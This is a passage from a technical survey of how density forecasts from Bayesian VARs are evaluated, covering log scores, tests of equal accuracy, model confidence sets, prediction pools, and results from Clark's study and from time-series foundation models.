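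Standard stochastic volatility models assume that changes in variance persist, so one extreme month widens the forecast densities for years. *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility* (Carriero, Clark and colleagues, 2022) adds an outlier component to a model of 16 monthly US series. Each month, each variable's shock has a small probability of being an outlier, and the model multiplies an outlier's standard deviation by a number between 2 and 20 for that month only. With an outlier probability of 2 per cent, a shock of six standard deviations would receive a log score of −7.5, compared with −18.9 under the normal density. In an ordinary month, the outlier component lowers the score by about 0.02.

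Carriero and colleagues compared the models by their summed log predictive scores. The outlier model scored best over the pandemic and also did well in earlier turbulent periods, but standard stochastic volatility was better in the calm years from 1985 to 2007. In forecasts for 1975 to 2017, a version with both outliers and Student t shocks was modestly better than standard stochastic volatility. *Comparing Stochastic Volatility Specifications for Large Bayesian VARs* also found that adding an outlier component improved the marginal likelihood on pre-pandemic data.

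The outlier component has an advantage in a test that uses only the information available at each forecast date, because nobody has to specify in advance which months are outliers. A forecaster at the start of March 2020 could not have known to drop or rescale that month, so a test can apply those treatments only at later origins. The component comes from a 2016 model of inflation by James Stock and Mark Watson, so it was available before the pandemic. Even so, a model can give realistic probabilities to extreme outcomes only if its estimates allow for them. *Fast and Order-invariant Inference in Bayesian VARs with Non-Parametric Shocks* (2023), which lets the data determine the shape of the shock distribution, reports that similar outliers in the estimation sample raise the density the model gives to new ones.

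Down-weighting a month limits its effect on the estimated coefficients, but the forecast still starts from the latest data. In an autoregression with a coefficient of 0.5, a fall of 15 per cent this month implies a fall of 7.5 per cent next month, no matter how the economist estimated the coefficient. Carriero and colleagues therefore also tried treating extreme observations as missing, which replaces them in the starting point as well. They identified these observations by their distance from the series' median. The resulting densities could be considerably narrower than those of the outlier models.

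### Forecasters trained once on large data sets

Time-series foundation models are neural networks trained on very large collections of series and then applied to new series without re-estimation. *MACROCAST* distinguishes two ways in which this training can leak information. Temporal contamination occurs when the training data include outcomes that the model later forecasts. Revision bias occurs when the training data contain revised figures that no forecaster had at the time. Truncating the input data at each forecast origin removes neither, because the leaked information is in the model's parameters.

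It is hard to rule out that a foundation model was trained on the data used to test it. Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, cite research finding that, of 401 data sets used to evaluate 22 foundation models, only about 6 per cent had never appeared in any model's training data. They tested Google's TimesFM-3, released in August 2026, on 101 macroeconomic series observed after the end of its documented training data. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of classical methods. Testing only on later outcomes avoids overlap with the training data but leaves a short sample with few recessions.

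The developers of MACROCAST, which came out in June 2026, instead made the model cheap enough to update at every vintage. It has about one million parameters, compared with 120 million for Chronos-2, a leading general-purpose model. Training has two stages:

1. Pretraining uses about ten million artificial series, with no economic data, and takes roughly one day on a single graphics processor. The developers do this once.
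2. Fine-tuning adapts the model to each monthly vintage of FRED-MD and takes nine minutes. The developers estimate BVARs, factor models and autoregressions on that vintage, and train the network on data simulated from them, together with reshuffled blocks of the vintage itself. The whole update takes less than 45 minutes.

The test covers 123 monthly US series and about 300 forecast origins from August 1999 to December 2024. Outcomes come from the vintage published about six months after the target month, and the test excludes forecasts for January to June 2020. The benchmark is an autoregression with one lag, or AR(1). The comparison BVAR has a conjugate prior, with hyperparameters that maximise the marginal likelihood. The table gives the median across series of each model's root mean squared error divided by the AR(1)'s, so values below 1 are improvements on the AR(1).

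| Months ahead | BVAR | Chronos-2 | MACROCAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.991 | 0.977 | 0.971 |
| 3 | 1.017 | 0.993 | 0.987 |
| 6 | 1.013 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| 12 | 1.029 | 0.996 | 0.995 |

MACROCAST beat the AR(1) for roughly 80 per cent of combinations of series and horizon, but the typical gain was only 3 per cent one month ahead and 0.5 per cent a year ahead. Results for single series varied much more. One month ahead, MACROCAST's error for payroll employment was 25 per cent below the AR(1)'s, and the BVAR's was 14 per cent below. For unemployment, the BVAR's error was 19 per cent below the AR(1)'s, and MACROCAST's was 4 per cent below. For the federal funds rate, the BVAR's error was 56 per cent above the AR(1)'s. The developers caution that they transformed this series to make it stationary, which may explain why the BVAR did worse than in earlier studies.

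The test still involves some hindsight, because the developers took the transformation of each series and the list of series to exclude from work that used the full revised sample. They acknowledge this, and it affects the benchmarks as well.

All these results concern the median forecast, so they do not show how MACROCAST would compare with a BVAR on the log predictive score. The model produces nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, but these don't determine a density. If the quantiles are accurate, a fifth of outcomes will fall outside that range, where log scores differ most, and an economist would have to assume a shape for the tails to compute a log score there.

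## Ranking models and testing score differences

For each forecast date, the economist subtracts the benchmark's log score from each rival model's, then summarises the differences. An average, a running total and a test statistic computed from the same differences can lead to different conclusions.

### Average and cumulative differences

Exponentiating an average difference in log scores gives the ratio of the geometric means of the two models' predictive densities at the outcomes. If a rival's average score is 0.10 above the benchmark's, its geometric mean density is about 10.5 per cent higher, because $e^{0.10}=1.105$. A percentage change in the score itself is not meaningful, because the score's level depends on the units of the data, so *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* excludes the log score from its percentage measures of improvement.

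Average scores over a long period can hide a reversal in the ranking of two models. Amisano and Geweke (2012), in *Prediction Using Several Macroeconomic Models*, forecast seven US series one quarter ahead: growth in consumption, investment, income and wages, plus hours worked, inflation and the federal funds rate. Their models included a VAR with four lags and a Minnesota prior, and a dynamic factor model in which three unobserved factors drive the common movements of the seven series and five others, such as stock returns. Every estimation sample began in 1951 and ended in the quarter before the one being forecast, and all the data were revised figures from February 2012. The table gives the factor model's lead over the benchmark VAR in the joint log score.

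| Period | Quarters | Total lead | Average lead per quarter | Running total at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–84 | 76 | +68.4 | +0.90 | 68.4 |
| 1985–2007 | 92 | −27.1 | −0.29 | 41.3 |
| 2008–11 | 16 | −2.7 | −0.17 | 38.6 |

Over the whole period, the factor model's total log score is 38.6 log units higher than the VAR's, or 0.21 per quarter. If the test had started in 1985, the VAR's total would have been about 30 higher. A plot of the factor model's running lead would climb until 1984 and then drift down. The slope over any stretch is the average lead per quarter in that stretch, and a sudden jump marks a single quarter with a large score difference.

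### Joint and marginal scores

The joint score for two variables is the sum of the score for each variable alone, called its marginal score, and a third part:

$$\ln f(y_1,y_2)=\ln f_1(y_1)+\ln f_2(y_2)+\ln c(y_1,y_2).$$

The last term depends only on how the model links the two variables, and it is zero if the model treats them as independent. A rival model can therefore have a higher log score than the benchmark for each variable separately but a lower joint log score.

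Suppose, as earlier, that the forecast errors for inflation and the interest rate have standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The rival has the correct standard deviations but assumes the errors are independent. The benchmark has the correct correlation but standard deviations of 1.2.

| Part of the score | Rival's expected lead per quarter |
|---|---|
| Inflation | +0.03 |
| Interest rate | +0.03 |
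| Link between them | −0.51 |
| Joint score | −0.45 |

The relevant ranking depends on how the forecast will be used. The rival is the better choice for an economist who needs only an inflation forecast, but the benchmark is better for one who needs the probability that inflation and interest rates rise together.

One badly forecast variable can also dominate a joint score. For each series, Amisano and Geweke checked how well each model's probabilities matched the frequency of actual outcomes. Their test statistic for the federal funds rate was between 979 and 4,179, depending on the model, and it was no higher than 109 for any other series. The joint ranking therefore probably depends heavily on how the models forecast interest rates in the 1970s and early 1980s, and the marginal scores would show how much.

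### Two readings of the same lead

Suppose a rival model beats a BVAR by an average of 0.10 log units per quarter over 100 quarters. Suppose also that the long-run standard deviation of the score differences, which allows for correlation between quarters, is 0.8.

The total lead over the 100 forecasts is 10 log units. On a fixed data set, with one-step scores and growing estimation samples, this is a Bayes factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. But the average lead is 0.1 with a standard error of $0.8/\sqrt{100}=0.08$, so the t statistic is 1.25. If the true average difference were zero, a t statistic at least this far from zero would occur about one time in five.

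The Bayes factor measures how much these 100 quarters change the odds between the two models, assuming that one of them generated the data. It does not depend on other quarters that might have occurred. The t statistic measures how reliably the sign of the average lead can be inferred from the 100 quarters, viewed as a sample from a longer history, and it does not require either model to be true.

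In this example, the two readings differ so much because both models fit poorly. If the rival were true, the expected ratio of the benchmark's density to the rival's would be 1, as in the earlier proof that the true density wins. Write $d$ for the score difference, so that this ratio is $e^{-d}$. If the differences are independent and normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, then

$$E\big[e^{-d}\big]=e^{-m+s^2/2}=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m=\frac{s^2}{2}=0.32 .$$

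By the same argument, the mean would be −0.32 if the benchmark were true. The observed mean of 0.10 is 5.25 standard errors above this value and 2.75 below the 0.32 expected if the rival were true. Half the difference between the squares of these distances is $(27.56-7.56)/2=10$, which equals the log Bayes factor. The data fit the rival much better than the benchmark, but they are hard to reconcile with either.

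An economist choosing between the two models for next quarter should still pick the rival, because its expected lead is positive despite the low t statistic. Claiming that the rival generally forecasts better requires more evidence. With the same mean and standard deviation, the t statistic would reach 1.96 only after 246 quarters, or about 61 years.

### The equal-accuracy test

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the t test for point forecasts in 1995. Amisano and Giacomini (2005) extended it to the log score in *Comparing Density Forecasts via Weighted Likelihood Ratio Tests*. Mitchell and Hall (2005) derived an equivalent test from the Kullback-Leibler divergence in *Evaluating, comparing and combining density forecasts using the KLIC*.

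Let $d_t$ be the rival's score minus the benchmark's for outcome $t$, let $P$ be the number of outcomes and let $h$ be the forecast horizon. The statistic is

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{\hat\omega/\sqrt P},\qquad \hat\omega^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j ,$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference and $\hat\gamma_j$ is the sample covariance between differences $j$ quarters apart. The sum stops at $h-1$ because forecasts made $h$ or more quarters apart have no future shocks in common.

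For one-step forecasts this leaves only $\hat\gamma_0$, the ordinary variance. That can be too small, because a model's advantage often lasts several quarters, for instance through a recession. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.28 between neighbouring quarters, which decays geometrically with distance. The long-run standard deviation is then

$$0.6\sqrt{\frac{1+0.28}{1-0.28}}=0.8 .$$

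Ignoring the correlation would raise the t statistic in the example from 1.25 to 1.67, making it significant in a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. Economists therefore often include more covariances, using weights that Whitney Newey and Kenneth West proposed in 1987. The weights decline with the lag and ensure that the estimated variance is never negative. Even so, *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* warns that such variance estimates tend to be too low when scores are persistent and the sample is short, so the test finds too many significant differences.

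### Moving windows, nested benchmarks and revised data

The justification for comparing the t statistic with a normal distribution depends on how the economist re-estimates the models. Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White (2006) keep the estimation window at a fixed length while the number of forecasts grows. Estimation error then never disappears, so the score differences keep varying, and their average is approximately normal in large samples. Their test compares complete forecasting methods, including the window length and the prior. Clark and McCracken note that the approach places almost no restrictions on how the models are estimated, so it covers BVARs.

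With a growing window, the parameter estimates converge, which causes a problem when the rival nests the benchmark, meaning that the benchmark is a special case of the rival. For example, an autoregression is a VAR with zero coefficients on the other variables, and a constant-variance BVAR is a stochastic volatility model whose variances never change. If the benchmark's restrictions are true, the two densities become identical as the sample grows. The score differences and the variance in the denominator of the t statistic both shrink towards zero, and the statistic is then generally not normally distributed. Economists instead get critical values by bootstrap, simulating many artificial data sets in which the restrictions hold and repeating the whole forecast test on each. This is usually too slow for models that need their own simulation at every forecast origin.

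The two theories also concern different hypotheses. A bootstrap test of the nested model checks whether the extra variables have any predictive content. The fixed-window test checks whether the rival forecasts better with coefficients estimated from a limited sample. A VAR can include useful extra variables and still forecast worse than an autoregression because it has more coefficients to estimate.

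Clark and McCracken studied how the tests behave by simulating 2,000 histories of GDP growth, inflation and a three-month interest rate, starting with 80 quarters of data for estimation. They tested at the 10 per cent level whether a VAR's forecasts were better than those from autoregressions. They compared the log score statistic with a normal distribution, even though the estimation window grew.

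- When autoregressions generated the data and there were 120 forecasts, the log score test favoured the VAR in only 0.1 to 3.2 per cent of histories, depending on the variable and horizon. Rates below 10 per cent are correct here, since the VAR's noisier coefficients make its forecasts worse.
- When a VAR generated the data and there were 80 forecasts, the log score test detected the VAR's advantage for inflation one quarter ahead in 28.5 per cent of histories. A bootstrap test on squared errors, for the hypothesis of no predictive content, did so in 82.6 per cent.

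An insignificant log score difference is weak evidence against a rival model. Clark and McCracken found the test's results for growing windows reasonable but stress that using it with such windows has no theoretical basis. They also could not easily simulate data on which a VAR and an autoregression with estimated coefficients forecast equally well, so their simulations do not measure the test's true error rate in that case.

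Data revisions can change the variance needed to test score differences. Without revisions, estimation error often drops out of that variance if the economist judges models by the criterion used to fit them, as with least squares and squared errors or maximum likelihood and the log score. With revisions, the economist estimates the coefficients from mature figures but scores the forecasts against an early release, so estimation error may not drop out. Clark and McCracken (2007), in *Tests of Equal Predictive Ability with Real-Time Data*, worked out the theory for point forecasts from nested and non-nested linear regressions. Many of the statistics are still approximately normal, but with a different variance, so the ordinary formula can give the wrong t statistic. Their results do not cover log score comparisons between BVARs in real time.

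### Comparing many rivals

With many rival models, some will beat the benchmark by luck. If twelve rivals are exactly as good as the benchmark and the tests are independent, there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one test will be significant at the 5 per cent level.

A model confidence set, which Peter Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason proposed in 2011, avoids this by testing the models as a group. The benchmark has no special role in the test.

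1. Start with all the models and test the hypothesis that they have the same expected score. The usual statistic is the largest gap, in standard errors, between one model's average score and the group's, and a bootstrap of the scores gives the critical value.
2. If the test rejects the hypothesis, remove the model with the worst standardised score.
3. Repeat until the test no longer rejects.

In large samples, the surviving set contains the best model with at least the chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. The set is larger when the data do not clearly separate the models. In the 100-quarter example, the rival and the BVAR would both stay in the set at the 90 per cent level. The set does not rank its members, and a poor model with very erratic scores can stay in it because its shortfall is hard to measure.

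In *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, Marc-Oliver Pohle, Tanja Zahn and Sebastian Lerch report confidence intervals for a skill score instead of test decisions. The score is the percentage by which a model reduces the benchmark's average loss. They resample blocks of consecutive quarters to preserve the correlation over time, then widen the intervals so that all of them hold at once. With three variables and eight horizons, each of the 24 intervals extends 2.87 standard errors either side of the estimate, compared with 1.64 for a single 90 per cent interval.

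Their economic example, the comparison of drifting and constant BVARs mentioned earlier, covers US GDP growth, inflation and the federal funds rate. Each estimate uses a moving window of 120 quarters, and the 116 quarters of outcomes run from 1991 to 2019. They score the densities with the CRPS and its multivariate version, the energy score, so the results do not carry over directly to log scores.

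| Density forecast | Skill of the drifting model | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All variables and horizons together | 6.2% | −2.3% to 14.7% |
| GDP growth, one quarter ahead | 4.9% | −3.9% to 13.7% |
| Federal funds rate, one quarter ahead | 33.2% | 16.3% to 50.2% |

Even with 29 years of outcomes, the overall gain could be zero. There is clearly a gain for the interest rate, but its size is uncertain. Allowing for correlation over time roughly doubled the width of the intervals, before any adjustment for multiple comparisons. The same method works for differences in log scores, with the result in log units.

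### Quarters that decide the total

Log score differences are largest in the quarters that every model forecasts badly. In Amisano and Geweke's study, the quarterly scores of any two models had a correlation above 0.9, mostly because of such quarters. In the 50 quarters with the lowest average scores, the factor model scored nearly as well as an average of all three models' densities, while the VAR fell behind by much more than it caught up in the other 134.

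The same study shows that turbulent periods can reverse a conclusion about method. Ignoring parameter uncertainty by using only the most probable parameter values lowered the VAR's log predictive score by 144 from 1966 to 1984, but raised it by 8 from 1985 to 2007, because narrower densities score well in calm times.

Different crises can also favour different models. Hiraki, Chib and Omori (2026), in *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels*, let volatility affect the level of 20 US series as well as their variance, and compared this model with a VAR with stochastic volatility. During the 2008 financial crisis, a version with persistent common factors forecast more of the series better than the benchmark. During the pandemic, a version with static factors outperformed.

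Suppose one quarter in the 100-quarter example contributed 7 of the 10 log units. If the differences are independent, removing that quarter lowers the Bayes factor from 22,000 to 20 and the t statistic from 1.25 to about 0.75. The t statistic falls less because an extreme quarter raises both the average and the standard error. If the entire lead came from one quarter and the models tied in all the others, the t statistic would be about 1, however large the lead.

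Excluding quarters because their outcomes were extreme is a form of the improper weighting described earlier, and it favours narrow densities. When growth follows the earlier density N(2, 4), that density should beat N(2, 1) by 0.81 per quarter on average. Dropping outcomes more than 4 points from the centre, about 5 per cent of quarters, cuts the lead to 0.47. Dropping those more than 2.5 points away, about 21 per cent, puts N(2, 1) ahead by 0.06. Economists who exclude extreme quarters argue that one freak event should not decide a ranking that they want to apply to ordinary times. The score in an extreme quarter also has the largest simulation error.

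The main result should usually include the extreme quarters, because giving them a reasonable probability is part of a density forecaster's job. A second total without them shows how much they matter. The economist should choose which dates to exclude before seeing the scores, and exclude the same dates for every model. If the ranking changes, the economist should report both totals in the main text and identify the quarters responsible.

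### Prediction pools

A ranking treats the models as competitors, but an economist can also combine them. A linear prediction pool is a weighted average of the models' densities,

$$p(y_t)=\sum_i w_i\,p_i(y_t),\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1 ,$$

and the optimal weights maximise the pool's total log score. In Geweke and Amisano (2009), in *Optimal Prediction Pools*, the first model gets all the weight in a pool of two only if the average ratio of the second model's density to the first's, over all the outcomes, is at most 1. The second model can be much worse overall and still fail to meet that condition, because a few quarters in which it did far better raise the average ratio.

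The growth densities N(2, 1) and N(2, 4) illustrate this. Over 19 quarters of 2.5 per cent growth followed by one of 6 per cent, the narrow density leads by 6.1 log units, a Bayes factor of about 440. But the ratio of the wide density to the narrow one averages 10.6, because it is about 200 in the last quarter. The optimal pool gives the wide density a weight of 11 per cent and beats the narrow density by 2.2 log units. Bayesian model averaging, which weights models by their posterior probabilities, would give the wide density only 0.2 per cent with equal prior odds.

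Model averaging assumes that one of the models is true, so as the sample grows it normally puts all its weight on one model. If none of the models is true, optimal pool weights usually stay spread across several. Geweke and Amisano found this in about 29 years of daily US stock returns. The best two-model pool beat the best single model by 37 log units, even though the pool did not include that model.

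The pool in Amisano and Geweke's macroeconomic study includes a VAR and, as its third model, a DSGE model. The weights in the table are the best with hindsight, and the last column shows how much the pool's score falls when a model is removed and the weights are re-optimised.

| Model | Total log score alone | Optimal weight | Loss if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor model | −1,083.9 | 0.32 | 32.2 |
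| DSGE model | −1,097.0 | 0.30 | 12.0 |
| VAR with a Minnesota prior | −1,122.4 | 0.38 | 12.7 |

The VAR ranks last on its own but gets the largest weight in the pool. It forecast best in the calm quarters, and the pool depends on the other two models in the turbulent ones. Removing the factor model lowers the pool's log score more than twice as much as removing the VAR, even though the factor model has a smaller weight.

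Equal weights scored −1,036.7, almost the same as optimal weights (−1,036.6) and about 47 points higher than the best single model. An economist choosing new weights every quarter from past scores would have scored −1,043.4, because the changing weights add noise. Bayesian model averaging scored −1,085.0, slightly worse than the factor model alone. All these figures come from revised data.

A model that scores worse than the BVAR benchmark may still improve the forecast when the two are pooled. The score difference does not show this, but an economist can check by pooling the two densities with equal weights, or with weights based on earlier quarters, and comparing the pool's score with the benchmark's.

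### Forecasts more than one step ahead

The sum of log scores is not a log Bayes factor at longer horizons. In *Bayesian ex Post Evaluation of Recursive Multi-Step-Ahead Density Prediction*, Pajor, Osiewalski and colleagues (2024) therefore propose a Bayes factor with two parts, one for the models' relative ability at the longer horizon and one for how the models are updated as new data arrive. In their simulations, the model that had generated the data scored best on the two parts combined, but a less adequate model could score best on the first part alone.

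The t test still applies, but consecutive year-ahead forecasts cover overlapping periods, so a surprise in one quarter affects several scores. A hundred quarters have room for only 25 year-long periods that don't overlap. A common small-sample correction, due to David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold, multiplies the t statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{P+1-2h+h(h-1)/P}{P}} .$$

The correction lowers the statistic by 3.5 per cent with 100 forecasts four quarters ahead, and by 19 per cent with 40 forecasts eight quarters ahead.

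The economist must also choose between iterated and direct forecasts. An iterated forecast runs the one-quarter VAR forward repeatedly, while a direct forecast regresses the value $h$ quarters ahead on today's data. Iteration is more common for VARs, but its forecasts are complicated functions of the coefficients, and Clark and McCracken explain that most of the theory for nested models covers only direct forecasts. With the conjugate prior, a direct BVAR also has an exact Student t density at any horizon. That density ignores the correlation between overlapping errors, though, so a direct benchmark and an iterated rival differ in more than their economic assumptions.

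## What comparisons against Bayesian VARs have found

A BVAR with constant variances is often easy to beat on the log score, largely because the size of economic shocks changes over time. The clearest evidence is Clark's real-time study of US growth, unemployment, inflation and the federal funds rate, which was a working paper in 2010 and was published in 2011. Ferreira and colleagues credit it with showing that stochastic volatility is crucial for density forecasts from BVARs, and write that a large literature has since confirmed this.

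### The models in Clark's study

Clark compared four kinds of model on the same vintages, from 1985:Q1 to 2009:Q1.

- The autoregressions forecast each variable from its own past. For inflation, the central forecast is simply the average of the last four quarters.
- The BVAR has four lags and a Minnesota prior with an overall tightness of 0.2 and a cross-variable tightness of 0.5. The prior mean for a variable's own first lag is 0.25 for growth and 0.8 for the other three.
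- The steady-state BVAR measures unemployment as a deviation from a slow-moving trend. It measures inflation and the funds rate relative to the long-run inflation forecast in the Blue Chip survey of professional forecasters. Its prior centres long-run growth on 3 per cent and the funds rate on 2.5 points above expected inflation.
- The last model adds stochastic volatility to the steady-state BVAR. The log of each shock variance follows a random walk,

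$$\ln\lambda_{i,t}=\ln\lambda_{i,t-1}+\nu_{i,t},\qquad \nu_{i,t}\sim N(0,\varphi_i).$$

Clark also ran the autoregressions with stochastic volatility and estimated every BVAR both recursively and on a moving window. He ignored revisions to unemployment and the funds rate because they are tiny or non-existent.

Hindsight had some influence on both sides of the comparison. Clark chose the autoregressions partly because earlier research had found their point forecasts accurate, which makes them harder to beat. He also set the prior for $\varphi_i$ higher than some earlier studies had, because economists already knew that volatility had changed a lot.

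### Converting Clark's scores

Clark's other results reveal the scale of his scores, for which lower is better. For the constant-variance autoregression for growth, the typical error was 1.783 points. The errors divided by the model's own standard deviation had a mean square of about 0.277, so that standard deviation was about 1.783/√0.277, or 3.39. The normal formula then gives an average log score of

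$$-0.92-\ln 3.39-\tfrac12(0.277)=-2.28 .$$

Clark reports 4.613 for this model. His formula is almost certainly minus twice the log score, which would be 4.56, since minus the log score would be only 2.28. Minus twice the log score is also −0.39 for unemployment, where he reports −0.342, and 2.98 for inflation, where he reports 2.945. The match is looser for the funds rate (1.64 against 2.013), but minus the log score would be only 0.82.

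Halving the paper's figures and reversing their sign therefore converts them to log units. The table shows the reported one-quarter scores, followed by each model's average lead per quarter over the moving-window BVAR in log units.

| Model | Paper's score, one quarter ahead | Lead, one quarter | Lead, two quarters | Lead, one year | Lead, two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressions, constant variances | 9.228 | −0.31 | −0.50 | −0.87 | −0.91 |
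| Autoregressions, stochastic volatility | 7.596 | +0.50 | +0.07 | −0.71 | −0.92 |
| BVAR, recursive | 8.860 | −0.13 | −0.14 | −0.16 | −0.08 |
| BVAR, moving window | 8.600 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady-state BVAR, recursive | 8.772 | −0.09 | −0.04 | +0.02 | +0.15 |
| Steady-state BVAR, moving window | 8.526 | +0.04 | +0.11 | +0.20 | +0.28 |
| Steady-state BVAR with stochastic volatility, recursive | 7.343 | +0.63 | +0.39 | +0.13 | +0.31 |
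| Steady-state BVAR with stochastic volatility, moving window | 7.345 | +0.63 | +0.51 | +0.37 | +0.60 |

Over the 95 one-quarter forecasts, the last model's lead adds up to about 60 log units.

Clark tested differences only between the moving-window BVARs, because the theory behind the test requires a fixed window. Adding stochastic volatility to the steady-state BVAR raised the score by 0.59 one quarter ahead (p < 0.001) and by 0.40 two quarters ahead (p = 0.021). The gains of 0.18 at one year (p = 0.393) and 0.32 at two years (p = 0.106) could be due to chance. The gain from adding the steady-state prior to the plain BVAR was insignificant one quarter ahead (p = 0.122) but significant at the three longer horizons (p between 0.018 and 0.044), as one would expect of a prior on long-run levels.

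### How much of the gain came from changing variances

The autoregression for inflation isolates the effect of stochastic volatility best. Because its coefficients are fixed, adding stochastic volatility raised its typical error by only 0.2 per cent, yet its log score rose by 0.08 per quarter. For growth, adding stochastic volatility made the autoregression's point forecasts 2.3 per cent worse but improved its log score by 0.23.

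Adding stochastic volatility to the steady-state BVAR improved forecasts of the funds rate the most. The score for the funds rate alone rose by 0.44 per quarter, compared with 0.11 for growth, 0.09 for unemployment and 0.05 for inflation. Part of this gain came from better point forecasts. With the moving window, the BVAR's typical error for the funds rate went from 8 per cent above that of the constant-variance autoregression to 6 per cent below it.

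The moving window partly substitutes for stochastic volatility. Switching from recursive estimation to the moving window raised the plain BVAR's one-quarter score by 0.13, but made no difference at that horizon when the model included stochastic volatility. Clark's charts suggest that the model with stochastic volatility gained its lead before about the late 1990s, when its intervals were mostly considerably narrower than those of the constant-variance models. By 2007 the turbulent years had dropped out of the moving window, and the two sets of intervals were fairly similar. The test ends in 2008:Q3, just before the worst of the financial crisis.

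The last model in the table leads a constant-variance BVAR by 0.63 per quarter, but it leads four separate autoregressions with stochastic volatility by 0.13. A model that ignores every link between the variables therefore achieves about four-fifths of the larger lead. Any rival with changing variances would get the same gain over the constant-variance BVAR, whatever else it contained.

The remaining 0.13 comes from the correlations between the variables' forecast errors, which the BVAR models. One quarter ahead, the four single-variable scores add up to almost the same total for the two models, 7.593 and 7.586 on the paper's scale, so the BVAR leads only on the joint score. At one year it leads by 1.08 log units, of which 0.42 comes from these correlations and the rest from better densities for the individual variables. At that horizon even the constant-variance BVAR beats the autoregressions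 with stochastic volatility, by 0.71, so the harder benchmark to beat depends on the horizon.

### What coverage and probability integral transforms add

A model can lead in log score even if its probabilities are wrong, so economists check calibration separately. A model is calibrated if events it gives a probability of 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time. The simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the model's 70 per cent intervals.

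A fuller check, which Geweke and Amisano also used, is the probability integral transform (PIT), the probability the model gave to a value at or below the outcome. If $F_t$ is the model's cumulative distribution, then

$$z_t=F_t(y_t),\qquad u_t=\Phi^{-1}(z_t),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into the matching value of a standard normal variable. If the one-step densities are right, the $u_t$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A variance of $u_t$ below 1 means that the densities are too wide, and correlation between neighbouring quarters means that the model repeats its mistakes.

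The table gives Clark's one-quarter-ahead results for the plain BVAR and for the steady-state BVAR with stochastic volatility (SV), both on the moving window.

| Variable | Coverage, BVAR | Coverage, SV | Variance of $u_t$, BVAR | Variance of $u_t$, SV | Correlation of $u_t$ with the previous quarter, SV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 82.1% | 70.5% | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| Unemployment | 82.1% | 72.6% | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
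| Inflation | 75.8% | 71.6% | 0.90 | 1.00 | −0.12 |
| Funds rate | 92.6% | 78.9% | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.48 |

The BVAR's densities were too wide, especially for the funds rate. A variance of 0.40 corresponds to a density about 1.6 times as wide as it should be. Adding stochastic volatility removed most of the excess width, which confirms that the higher score came largely from densities with a more accurate width.

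The last column shows a fault in the winning model's forecasts of the funds rate. When the rate was higher than forecast, it was likely to be so again the next quarter. The correlation of 0.48 means that last quarter's error could have explained about 23 per cent of the variance of this quarter's. If the errors were normal with a constant variance, using that information would have raised the score by about 0.13 per quarter, the same as the model's whole lead over the autoregressions with stochastic volatility. For the funds rate, both the model and the autoregression with stochastic volatility fail a joint test for a zero mean, a variance of 1 and no correlation (p < 0.001 and p = 0.009, respectively).

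An interval can also have nearly correct coverage when the forecasts are biased. Two years ahead, the plain BVAR's 70 per cent interval for the funds rate contained 70.5 per cent of outcomes, but 27.3 per cent fell below it and only 2.2 per cent above. The model overpredicted the rate by 1.25 points on average, and the interval was probably too wide, which kept coverage close to 70 per cent despite the bias.

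A perfectly calibrated model can still be nearly useless. Suppose inflation follows an autoregression with a coefficient of 0.8 and a shock variance of 1. If a forecaster issues the same long-run density every quarter, with a variance of 2.78, 70 per cent of outcomes will fall inside the 70 per cent interval. But the forecaster's log score will be 0.51 per quarter lower than that of one who uses last quarter's inflation. Clark reports log scores as well as coverage because coverage alone does not show this difference.

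Clark treats the p-values for these checks as rough guides, since the theory for the coverage test ignores errors in the estimated parameters.

### Tree-based VARs

Several recent models replace the BVAR's straight-line relationships with regression trees. A regression tree sorts quarters into groups by yes-or-no questions, such as whether inflation was above 4 per cent last quarter, and gives each group its own forecast. Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) add up many trees, with a prior that keeps each one simple.

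Clark, Huber and Koop (2025), in *A Flexible Approach to Augmenting a Bayesian VAR with Nonlinear Factors*, keep the linear VAR and add a few nonlinear factors that all the variables share, each the sum of 250 trees. They forecast 22 quarterly US series from revised data, with a sample that grows each quarter, and score the forecasts for the 88 quarters from 2002 to 2023. The benchmark is a BVAR with constant variances and a horseshoe prior instead of the Minnesota prior.

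They chose the energy score and the CRPS over the log score because of extremes such as the pandemic. The table shows the newer model's average energy score divided by the BVAR's, so values below 1 mean the newer model did better.

| Model and period | One quarter | One year | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight nonlinear factors, 2002–23 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Same, 2002–07 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
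| Same, 2008–19 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Same, 2020–23 | 1.06 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| VAR with drifting coefficients, 2002–23 | 1.12 | 1.15 | 1.38 | 0.99 |

The BVAR was nearly as good one quarter ahead over the whole period, and better from 2020 to 2023. It also beat the VAR with drifting coefficients at the first three horizons, probably because that model has too many coefficients to estimate with 22 variables.

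Simulated data support using nonlinear factors. With 16 artificial series, the factor model's joint log score was 2.35 to 6.68 higher than the BVAR's when the true relationships were nonlinear. When they were linear, the difference was between −0.33 and +0.16, so the extra flexibility did little harm to the forecasts.

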